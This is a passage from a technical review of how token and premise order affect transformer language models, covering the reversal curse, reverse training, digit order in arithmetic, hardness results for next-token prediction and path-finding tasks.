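Training determines what a state contains within the limits set by the mask. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a small GPT-2 model to solve chains of additions and subtractions without writing any steps, such as "a=1+4, d=5−a, c=1+d" followed by a request for c. When every training problem listed its steps in forward order, the model solved all problems of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had never seen problems that long. Activation patching located each intermediate result at the end of the step that produced it, as in the forward column of the worked case. Accuracy collapsed when the model could attend only to the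 current step, and recovered quickly when it could also attend to the previous one.

A model that Lin and colleagues trained on shuffled steps mostly did not store results step by step, even when the steps were in forward order and the mask allowed it. Instead, it tended to add and subtract the numbers directly, which works unless a variable is itself subtracted, as in "b=3−a". On five-step problems, it solved 43% in forward order, 38% in reverse order and 37% in random order. Accuracy on five-step problems was about 90% when no variable was subtracted and between 9% and 20% when one was.

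Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models that answered three-step problems without writing out intermediate steps. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted variables rose from none to two, whatever the order of the steps. Order mattered less than the type of equation. The causal mask was the same in every case, so it can't explain the drop.

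Forward order is not always best for a shallow model. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) reports that a three-layer transformer reached only 35% to 40% accuracy on four-step chains and generalized only to certain orders of the links. In one example, the chain includes the links 59 to 67, 67 to 74 and 74 to 42. The model's attention followed a clear pattern when the middle link came after the other two, but the pattern broke down when the middle link was moved earlier. When the middle link comes last, the model can attend from it to both neighbours and join them in one place, much like the merged rule in the worked case.

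## Training experiments: facts learned in one direction

The reversal curse is the failure of a model that learned "A is B" to give A when asked about B. Models score about 0% on reversed questions about invented facts, which researchers can be sure the model saw in only one order. The effect is now modest for real facts, which training text often states in several orders. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) found that GPT-5 did 9 points worse on reversed questions without thinking and 2 points worse with it. In training experiments, the curse comes mainly from which words a model had to predict during training, and much less from the causal mask.

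### What a training step asks for

Suppose a training document consists of one sentence, "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Call the name $A$ and the description $B$. The training penalty for this sentence is

$$-\log q(A) \;-\; \log q(\text{is} \mid A) \;-\; \log q(B \mid A \text{ is})$$

Lowering the last term makes the model more likely to produce the description after the name. No term contains $q(A \mid B \text{ is})$, the probability of the name after the description. The model predicts the name only in the first term, before it has read anything about the film. Bayes' rule would still give the answer, as with Paris and France in the background section, but only by comparing every name the model knows.

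*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named the effect, suggests that a training step may change the model's representation of Daphne Barrington so that it contains information about the film. Although it would make sense to also add information about her to the representation of the film, nothing in the step leads the model to do so, because the step depends only on how well the model predicted the film from the name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) likewise describes the training signal as intrinsically directional.

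Evidence from large models also supports this. Berglund and colleagues cite Grosse and colleagues (2023), who estimated how much individual training examples influence the output of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples with A before B strongly influenced the probability of B after A, while examples with B before A seemed to help only by making the words of B more likely in general.

### Invented celebrities and real parents

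For their main experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities and paired them at random. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first, and 30 that appeared in both orders in separate documents. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. The test questions were worded differently from the training text. The table shows how often the largest model (175 billion parameters) gave exactly the right answer.

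| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because it is harder to reproduce a whole description exactly than a name.

A score of 0% could hide partial learning, so the researchers also compared the probability the model gave to the correct name with the probability it gave to a random one. They ran this test on four sizes of GPT-3, three times each, and found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one, but all the runs used the same 30 facts, so they are not independent.

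The researchers varied the model's size and the training settings, switched to Llama models, and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, but none of these changes helped the models recall facts in the reverse order. Including some facts in both orders did not help either, although a good learner could have inferred from them that such facts can be reversed.

Word order had the same effect on instructions. Llama models trained on "Answer [question] with [answer]" gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when later asked the question. When the instruction was "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", they were right less than 7% of the time.

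Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked for a child of each parent, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

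This result is weaker evidence than the first experiment because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, and most of the parents are obscure. But the Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. This is probably because articles about celebrities mention their parents, while few texts start from the parent.

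### The same fact in the prompt

The reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples, then a statement in one order, and asked for it in the other. Every model size scored 100% in both directions except the smallest (350 million parameters), which scored 96.7% in one direction.

When a fact is in the prompt, the causal mask doesn't stop the model from using it in reverse, because the question comes after the fact. The model has no such text to attend to for a fact it learned in training, and must rely on its parameters. Models can reverse a statement in the prompt, so the reversal curse comes from what they store during training. Sensitivity to premise order is a different problem, because it arises when all the information is in the prompt.

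People also find it harder to recall memorized sequences backward. Berglund and colleagues note that most people recite the alphabet more slowly in reverse, but they know of no human effect as extreme as the one they found in language models.

### Inverse search in synthetic biographies

A fine-tuned model's earlier training could in principle cause the failure. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, ruled this out by training models from scratch and finding the same effect. They reported it within days of Berglund and colleagues.

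Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then tested inverse search, which means finding the person from the attributes. The models also trained on inverse questions and answers about half of the people, and were tested on the other half.

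Accuracy was near zero on every inverse question. The easiest version gave all six attributes and asked only for the first name. There were 400 possible first names, so a random guess would be right 0.25% of the time. Rewriting each biography five times, shuffling its sentences and repeating the full name in every sentence made no difference. Using larger models or biographies of up to 5 million people did not help either.

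A repeated name follows some of the attributes, but the model can copy it from earlier in the text, so it doesn't need to learn to predict it from the attributes. This is presumably why repeating the name failed, and why accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li delayed the name's first appearance to the second sentence, the third or the end.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. It could find the preceding verse in the Bible by writing out the verse number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This works because numbers appear both before and after each verse, so the model only has to recall text in forward order.

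The same left-to-right models could do the task when the biographies put the attributes before the name. This result supports a narrower claim than Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that the limitation is fundamental and caused by the left-to-right design.

### The factorization curse

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat the reversal curse as a case of a more general failure. The chain rule gives a text the same probability in every order, but a model suffers from the factorization curse if the probabilities it gives in one order do not match those it gives in another:

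$$\prod_t q(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)}) \;\neq\; \prod_t q(x_{\sigma_0(t)} \mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)})$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the training order, $\sigma$ is another order, and $\sigma(<t)$ stands for the tokens before position $t$ in $\sigma$.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally common names, each with its own description. A model trained with the name first assigns each name a probability of 0.001 and the right description after it 0.99, so the pair has a probability of about 0.001. In the other order, the description has a probability of 0.001, but the model does no better than chance on the name, so the right name also gets 0.001. The product is one in a million, about a thousand times too low.

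Kitouni and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to predict tokens in many orders. For each text, they hide a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and train the model to predict the hidden ones from the rest. Averaged over many texts, this amounts to predicting the tokens in every possible order. The method is closely related to the training of diffusion language models, which a later section covers. They compared it with ordinary next-token training, next-token training that also used copies of the text with all tokens reversed, and training that hides a fixed share of the tokens, as in BERT.

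| Task | Direction | Next token | With reversed copies | Fixed share hidden | Random share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial pairs | Forward | 100% | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Artificial pairs | Backward | 0% | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| Biographies (birth date and name) | Forward | 100% | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Biographies (birth date and name) | Backward | 0% | 0% | Not given | 68% |
| Wikipedia facts | Forward | 14% | Not given | 3.4% | 11% |
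| Wikipedia facts | Backward | 4.3% | Not given | 2.7% | 7.9% |

Reversing the order of all the tokens fails because it also reverses names, so the model learns to write "Barrington Daphne" after the film's title instead of "Daphne Barrington". Hiding a fixed share of the tokens fails partly because some of a long name often stays visible, and the model can infer the rest from it.

The method helped much less on real text. On the Wikipedia facts, it raised backward accuracy from 4.3% to 7.9% but lowered forward accuracy from 14% to 11%. Predicting a token from an arbitrary set of other tokens is harder than predicting the next one, and the models took much longer to learn the backward direction than the forward one.

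Kitouni and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned to reverse every relation, which would be a mistake with relations such as "Alice likes Bob". Their method passed this test. A model trained on copies with the entities swapped, and no marker to distinguish them from ordinary text, drew the wrong inference 44% of the time. Adding a marker eliminated these errors.

### Rival accounts of the cause

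Researchers have blamed the next-token objective, the dynamics of training, training data that state each fact in only one direction, and a failure to connect two representations of the same entity. These explanations overlap, but some experiments help distinguish them.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the training objective matters. It tests masked fine-tuning, which puts a copy of the fact with blanks in it before the full version, as in "[blank] is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*." The model still reads from left to right and predicts the next token, but it now has to predict the name after reading the description. The paper compares this method with BERT-style models, which fill in blanks without a causal mask. The table shows accuracy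 on reversed questions.

| Dataset | BERT-style training | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial pairs | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, the researchers never hid the source during training. The source is the entity that comes first in the original fact. Accuracy fell to zero, even in models without a causal mask. Models without the mask therefore still have the reversal curse if they are never trained to predict the source, while models trained to predict it can largely avoid the curse even with the mask.

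An earlier paper, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), supports the same conclusion. GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. Fine-tuning Llama with a new method, BICO, raised its accuracy by about 70 points. This gain is better evidence than the gap between GLM and Llama, because the two models differ in many ways.

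Even when the training objective doesn't require the reverse fact, it doesn't prevent the model from learning it, so theoretical work tries to explain why training settles on a one-way solution. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyses a simplified model that stores associations in a matrix, with separate blocks for forward and reverse facts. If the model trains only on forward facts, the reverse block stays at exactly zero, so the correct name scores no higher than any wrong one. This matches Berglund and colleagues' finding that the correct name was no more likely than a random one. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reports experiments in which the curse persisted across different vocabulary sizes, numbers of layers and ways of encoding position.

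The matrix result assumes the model never sees a reversed fact. Real models see many, and the result doesn't explain why they fail to learn a general rule from them.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even the whole internet would not contain every fact in both orders. Word and name frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are rare, so many facts appear only once and therefore in one direction. This is a good explanation of which facts a model fails to reverse, but not of why models can't generalize from the facts they see in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained small models on both directions of 19,800 facts and only the forward direction of 200 others, and the models trained to predict the next token still scored near 0% on reversing those 200.

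**Binding.** Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, try to explain this failure to generalize. They first trained ordinary left-to-right transformers, with no special training objective, on an easier version of the task. Each person or relation was a single symbol with its own representation, instead of a name made of several tokens. The models saw many facts in both directions and others in only one, and they learned to reverse the one-directional facts. Their mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, was between 0.81 and 0.98. When Wang and Sun replaced the symbols with two-token names, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

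They propose two causes. One is that a transformer represents an entity in its lower layers when reading the name and in its upper layers when predicting it, and doesn't learn that the two representations stand for the same thing. The model would then be unable to use what it learned about Mary Stone as the answer to a question when it reads her name.

The other is that entities with similar names interfere with each other during training. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the activations that two names produce in a layer, and $a$ and $b$ are the resulting representations of the two entities, a training step of size $\eta$ changes $a$ by

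$$\Delta a = -\eta\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

where $L$ is the training penalty. The first term is the change that $a$ needs, and the second is a change meant for $b$. If the overlap $\alpha\cdot\beta$ is half of $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2$, the unwanted change is half as strong as the wanted one, assuming gradients of equal size.

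Wang and Sun then built a model that predicts the representation of the next entity instead of its name. It learned to reverse facts, but did worse as it got deeper and as more entities shared a first or last name. A memory layer that keeps the names separate improved this model considerably but did not help a standard transformer, which suggests that the mismatch between the two representations is the main obstacle.

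This is the best available explanation of why examples of reversal don't teach models to reverse, but it comes from small models with artificial names. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their design relies on knowing in advance where each entity's representation is and that every name refers to a different entity. It is also unclear why they succeeded with single symbols when Coda-Forno and colleagues failed on artificial pairs, though Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 entities to teach the rule and trained for 3 million steps.

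Wang and Sun also connect the reversal curse to reasoning. Suppose a model has memorized "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z". It can recall 5 and 3 and add them, but must then connect the result, 8, back to Z, which is a reversal. On problems with hundreds or thousands of such facts, their model, which had memorized the facts, was more accurate than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were given the facts in random order in the prompt.

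### The curse in current models

Calderon and colleagues provide the best measurement on real facts. They tested 13 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For example, the article on Oasis names the band before it names the Boardwalk, the club where the band played its first gig. So a direct question asks where Oasis played its first gig, and a reverse question asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

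A model may answer a question wrongly because it lacks the fact or because it fails to retrieve it, so Calderon and colleagues first tested whether the model had encoded each fact. They gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a direct question. They counted a fact as encoded if most of the model's answers on either task were correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts.

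The table shows how often three of the models then answered questions about encoded facts correctly, without the article.

| Model | Direct question | Reverse question | Gap | Gap with thinking | Multiple choice, direct | Multiple choice, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 74.0% | 9.0 | 2.0 | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | 83.0% | 5.8 | 2.2 | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 77.4% | 8.5 | 7.2 | 85.1% | 92.0% |

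Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. The gaps were far smaller than in the experiments with invented facts, probably because many of these facts also appear the other way round in other texts. Thinking nearly closed the gap for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which learned to think in training, but did little to close it for GPT-4.1, which thought only because it was prompted to.

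The gap may understate the effect of direction. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did better on the reverse questions in multiple choice, which suggests that those answers are easier to pick out. If they are also easier to produce, the models should have done better on the open-ended reverse questions too if direction had no effect, but they did worse.

### Is the curse a failure of recall?

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions and have trouble only recalling it in reverse. Their main evidence is that reverse questions are no harder than direct ones in multiple choice. If the models lacked the reverse association, they argue, reverse questions should be harder in any format. As further support, thinking in models trained to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and far fewer of those that were not encoded.

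This conclusion follows partly from the definitions. Both tests of encoding run forward, from the start of the article to the answer, so a fact the model stored only in the forward direction would count as encoded, and an inability to reverse it would count as a failure of recall.

The multiple-choice result also has another explanation. A model that sees "Oasis" among the options can recall forward where Oasis played its first gig and check whether the answer matches. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, ran the experiment that tests this. (They are a different team from the one that studied arithmetic shortcuts in the previous section.) They fine-tuned six chat models on invented celebrities, some introduced name first and others description first, and asked open questions and questions with four options. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with open answers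 scored by how much of the correct answer they contained:

| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4 | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description | 2.7 | 78.3% |
| Description first | Description | 86.1 | 31.4% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9 | 28.1% |

The second row reproduces Calderon and colleagues' finding that a model can choose an answer it cannot produce. In the third row, by contrast, the model could produce the right name from a description, but when it had to choose the name from four options, it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. All six models showed this pattern.

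Lin and colleagues attribute it to a bias toward starting from names. When they asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, the fact began with a name in 70% to 100% of cases. Starting from a name works if the name came before the description in the training text. If the description came first, the model has to reverse the fact to recall it from the name, and it fails even though it learned the fact.

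Success in multiple choice doesn't show that a model has stored a fact in both directions. Calderon and colleagues are right in the weaker sense that the information is in the model and a suitable cue can bring it out. These results can't show whether the cue triggers a stored reverse association in GPT-5 or only the forward one.

Thinking may help in the same way, since a model can propose its own candidates. To find the band that first played at the Boardwalk, it could list bands from Manchester and recall where each one started. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts by fine-tuning and then trained it to think about them. The model proposed answers and checked them, but it still could not reverse a fact directly. It scored well above chance but well below a model with the facts in its prompt,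 because its checks were often unreliable. Guessing and checking should also work less well when the question gives few clues, as with "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

### Reverse training and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to train the model on each text in both directions. Golovneva and colleagues do this with reverse training, which adds a reversed copy of every training text and keeps the usual next-token objective. The reversed text acts something like a second language, so learning it does not much disrupt the model's handling of ordinary text.

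Success depends on which parts of the text stay in their normal order. Golovneva and colleagues compared several methods on artificial pairs of names, half of which also appeared in reverse during training. The table shows accuracy on the other half.

| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Every word reversed | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
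| Names kept whole | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random segments of up to 3 words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Random segments of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cutting the text into random segments and reversing the order of the segments works without a program to find the names, provided the segments can be as long as the names.

They also fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on the invented celebrities. Keeping names whole in the reversed text raised accuracy at finding a name from its description from 0% to 89.7%. Accuracy at finding a description from a name rose only from 4.0% to 6.0%, because the model still produced descriptions backward. Reversing the order of random segments of up to 25 tokens raised the two scores to 99.0% and 70.0%.

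Reverse training did not completely solve inverse search. On the synthetic biographies, models trained with random segment reversal identified a person from all six attributes 99.8% of the time, but almost never from the birth date alone. Golovneva and colleagues think the model learns to predict the name from all the attributes together because the name comes at the end of a reversed biography.

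Reverse training also produced only small gains on ordinary text. Given ten attempts to name a parent's celebrity child, a model with 1.4 billion parameters was right at least once in 10.4% of cases with reverse training and 3.9% without it. Both models had processed 2 trillion tokens, but the reverse-trained model had seen only half as much distinct text. Across nine standard benchmarks, reverse training with random segments averaged 48.8%, compared with 49.4% for standard training with the same computation and 47.5% for standard training on the same text. Reverse training is therefore most useful when text is scarcer than computing power.

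Masked fine-tuning and reverse training probably both work by adding a second copy of a fact, not by teaching the model that the two directions are equivalent. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal states of models that had learned to answer in both directions. The state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish pairs made up of a fact and its reverse from certain other pairs of facts. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complex connection is still possible.

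If these methods add facts one at a time, they should not help with facts that training never reversed. Chaudhry and colleagues tested a related method, in which a language model reads the training facts and writes out further facts that follow from them, and found no measurable improvement on a second set of facts that had not gone through this process. But the model they had trained to think did about as well on the second set as on the first, including on facts it could work out by combining others.

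## Theory and synthetic tasks: the order in which an answer is written

By the chain rule, the probability of a text can be calculated by predicting its tokens in any order, but some orders make the individual predictions much harder. When adding numbers, people write the sum from the right, one column at a time, whereas a language model normally writes it from the left and has to begin with the digit that can depend on every column. Small transformers learn addition faster and more accurately when they write the answer backward. For some artificial texts, no model of reasonable size can compute the left-to-right predictions. These difficulties come from generation order, and they shrink when a model can work in a better order before it answers.

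### Adding from the left and from the right

Written in reverse, the answer to 357 + 685 = 1042 comes out as 2, 4, 0, 1, and each digit needs one column and one carry:

| Digit written | Column | Carry in | Total | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 + 5 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 + 8 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 + 6 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | (none) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A model can work out each carry from the previous column, even though the answer doesn't record it. If 7 + 5 has a 2 written under it, the total was 12, so the carry is 1.

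When the answer is written from the left, its first digit is 1 only if the hundreds column reaches 10. Since 3 + 6 is 9, that requires a carry from the tens, which can depend on the units. In this sum the tens carry regardless of the units, but a model has to use the tens digits to determine that. In 357 + 642 = 999 the first digit depends on the units, since raising 642 to 643 changes the answer to 1000.

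*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) states two lemmas about the order in which a program writes the digits of a sum. A program that starts from the left needs every digit of both numbers before it writes anything, while one that starts from the right needs only the current column and the carry.

A transformer with 10.6 million parameters, trained from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits, scored 87.18% when it wrote answers normally and 99.97% when it wrote them in reverse. Accuracy with normal answers levelled off at slightly over 85% even with 10,000 training examples, while accuracy with reversed answers rose from almost nothing to nearly perfect between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. The gap widened for numbers of up to 10 digits, because the normal format needed more examples with each added digit while the reversed format needed about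 the same number.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the first two digits of a three-digit answer with random wrong ones and had the model write the third. The reversed model wrote exactly the right digit 81.26% of the time and was never off by more than 1, the error a wrong carry would cause. The normal model was right only 49.88% of the time. That digit is the units digit, which doesn't depend on a carry, so the normal model had evidently not learned to add column by column.

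The reversed format makes each step easy, but that doesn't fully explain how models learn. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tracked small transformers' errors on each digit of four-number sums during training. In both formats, the models learned the high digits before the low ones, the opposite of the order people use. One plausible reason is that the leading digits of the inputs already give a good estimate of the leading digit of the sum, so a model can reduce its training loss early without learning to carry.

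Reversal did not teach a general method either. Lee and colleagues' models were accurate on the lengths they had trained on but struggled with others, even when only one length had been left out of training. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, also wrote numbers lowest digit first, but added a signal to each digit marking its place in the number. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, their models reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. Much of the trouble with longer sums therefore came from failing to match up the right digits.

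A model that thinks first can avoid the problem by adding from the right in its thinking and then copying the result out from the left. Lee and colleagues' small models reached 100% accuracy with 2,000 examples when they wrote out each column's digit and carry before a normally ordered answer, and with only 1,000 when they wrote a more detailed explanation. Models that wrote the answer in reverse without writing out any steps needed more than 4,000.

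The order of the intermediate steps also matters. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of handling negative results in subtraction. The first worked through the columns and corrected the sign at the end. The second began by deciding which number was larger and swapped them if necessary. This method did considerably worse, and most of its errors came from the initial comparison.

### Texts that are easy to check and hard to continue

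Addition from the left takes more work per digit, but any computer can do it. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved that for some texts the next-token probabilities are too hard to compute at all in reasonable time, although scoring a finished text is easy. (This is a different team from the two led by other researchers named Lin in earlier sections.)

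Each of their texts is a logical formula followed by a solution, which is a string of 0s and 1s that makes the formula true. One example is

$$(A_1 \lor \lnot A_2 \lor A_3) \land (A_1 \lor \lnot A_4)$$

followed by 1101, which sets $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_4$ to true and $A_3$ to false. Checking the text only requires substituting the values. Every valid text $x$ of length $|x|$ receives the score $(1/3)^{|x|+1}$, and every other text receives 0. The scores add up to a finite total, so dividing by that total gives a probability distribution.

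All solutions to a formula have the same length, so they are equally probable. The formula above has 11 solutions, and 8 of them begin with 1, so the next token after the formula is 1 with probability 8/11. A model has to take all the solutions into account before it writes the first digit.

In general this is as hard as solving the formula. For any formula $F$, we can build the longer formula "$B$ is false, or $F$ is true", with the new variable $B$ listed first. The longer formula always has solutions, because $B$ can be false, but it has one beginning with 1 exactly when $F$ has a solution. So a model that could tell whether the probability of 1 is above zero could decide whether any formula has a solution. That is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Solutions to such problems are easy to check, but computer scientists believe they are hard to find.

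The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. This means that some problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input length) cannot be solved in polynomial time, even with precomputed help of polynomial size for each input length. The help corresponds to a model's trained parameters. Under this assumption, a program can score some distributions in polynomial time, but no autoregressive model can give their next-token probabilities if its parameters and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the text, however much data or training it gets.

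Lin and colleagues also proved stronger versions. Such a model can't give a probability above zero to all the valid texts and only those. It can't always rank texts in the right order, or estimate the non-zero next-token probabilities to within any constant factor, even if it uses randomness for the estimates.

The result doesn't show that ordinary language is one of these distributions, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether most sets of easily checked texts have the problem. The result concerns how the required model size grows with text length, so it gives no length at which a particular model must fail. A large enough model could store the answers for every text up to a fixed length. The result is also about writing an answer, so it can't explain why shuffling the premises would lower a model's accuracy when the solution stays the same and is just as easy.

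Hidden text can remove the limit if it comes before the visible text, but not if it comes after, because by then the model has already had to produce the hard tokens. A model could pick a solution in its hidden text and then write a formula that the solution satisfies, much as the program in Cao and Vempala's example could choose two primes before printing their product. This works only if the model chooses the formula. If a user supplies one, the model still has to search for a solution, and under the same assumption no polynomial amount of thinking is enough for every formula.

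### A path whose first step is the hard one

A simpler task shows how training can fail on a hard first token even when an easy method exists. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) gave models a graph in which several separate paths lead from a single starting point. The prompt lists the links in random order, then names the start and a goal at the end of one path, and the model must write that path.

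For example, the links might be 8→1, 5→7, 3→9, 5→2, 7→3 and 2→8, with start 5 and goal 9. The answer is 5, 7, 3, 9. The only choice is at 5, which links to both 7 and 2. The easiest way to decide is to work back from the goal. Only 3 leads to 9, and only 7 leads to 3, so 7 must come after 5.

In training, a next-token model receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer at every position, which is called teacher forcing. To predict 3, it looks up the link that begins with the previous node, 7. The same look-up works for every node except the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer.

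Once the model has learned the look-up, only predicting the first node still trains it to search backward. A partly correct search doesn't help with that prediction, because one wrong step leads to the wrong place. If a model had 10 candidate operations for each of 5 steps, it would have to find the one correct combination among 100,000.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs of a single shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. They also tried two changes to the training. One had the model write the path from the goal back to the start. The other replaced the correct earlier nodes in the input with dummy tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text:

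| Paths | Nodes per path, with the start | Guessing a path | Normal training | Path reversed | Earlier nodes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

GPT-2 Large never beat guessing with normal training. When trained to write the path in reverse, it solved the task on every graph, because each node then has only one possible successor. The researchers also trained a small transformer and a Mamba model from scratch, and both showed the same difference except on the graph with 20 paths, where neither order worked. Hiding the earlier nodes was less reliable. It worked for GPT-2 Large on most of the short graphs, but for only one of the two smaller models, and only on the smallest graph. Where it worked,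 the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first and then worked backward.

Two further tests support Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation. When they replaced the first node with a random neighbour of the start, the models followed the path from that neighbour in at least 95.9% of cases on graphs with up to 10 paths, whether or not it led to the goal. When they removed the rest of the path and trained a model to predict only the first node, it still failed. In normal training, the later nodes therefore stop helping the model learn the first one, but they don't mislead it.

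With the correct first node supplied, accuracy hardly fell even on paths of 40 nodes, so errors building up along the path were not the problem.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories, where a writer must plan a twist before writing the scenes that prepare for it. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

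### Replies to the path-finding result

Researchers have since disputed what the failure shows about next-token prediction. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) found versions of the task that models could learn with teacher forcing, and attributed part of the difficulty to how the prompt represents the graph.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, went further and called the claim against next-token training unfounded or at least extremely limited. Frydenlund first reproduced the failure in a small transformer on graphs with as few as nine nodes, and then made the task learnable through several separate changes:

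- listing the links of each path in order, though still mixed in with links from other paths
- hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier nodes during training
- naming a random node on the path as the target, so that some problems need fewer steps
- training on graphs with paths of different lengths
- training on certain branching trees and testing on the original graphs

The first change connects the task to premise order. When the links are in random order, the link that continues a path may come before or after the one it continues, so a model with a causal mask has to learn two ways of joining them. Putting the links in order leaves only one way to learn, and Frydenlund concludes that the causal mask accounts for some of the task's difficulty.

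According to Frydenlund, the other changes work by supplying easier versions of the same problem. A model that can go back one step from a nearby target can build on that to go back two. When every problem has the same length and the target is always at the far end, the model has no easier cases to learn from.

In another experiment, the model first had to write the two ends of each path in pairs, which involves no choice between paths, and then write the path. It learned to do both in only 4 of 80 trials. The hard part therefore seems to be following a chain of links rather than choosing between paths.

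The changes worked on small graphs but became less reliable as the number or length of the paths grew. Some were also sensitive to the experimental setup. For example, choosing random targets succeeded in only 3 of 20 trials under conditions closer to the original experiment, with a fixed set of training graphs, more labels than nodes and the question after the graph.

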